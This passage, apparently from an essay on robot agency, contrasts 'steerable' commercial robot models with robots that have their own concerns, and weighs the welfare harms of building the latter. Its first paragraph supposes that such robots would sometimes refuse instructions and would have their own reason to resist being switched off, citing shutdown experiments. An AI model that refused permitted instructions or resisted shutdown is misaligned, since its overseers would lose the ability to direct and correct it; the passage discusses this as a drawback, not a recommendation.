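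Commercial developers are aiming at nearly the opposite of a robot with its own concerns. Ai and colleagues call their model "steerable" and count it as a success that the model will put dishes in the bin when told to. Robots with their own concerns might be better at looking after themselves in places where nobody can repair them, as Froese and Ziemke hoped. But they would sometimes refuse instructions and would have a reason of their own to resist being switched off, which the models in the shutdown experiments probably did not have.

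People could also harm these robots. An owner who let one run down, or made it work in conditions that wore out its body, would be harming the robot itself as well as damaging property. This is a strong reason not to build one just for housework, which a robot with nothing at stake can also do.
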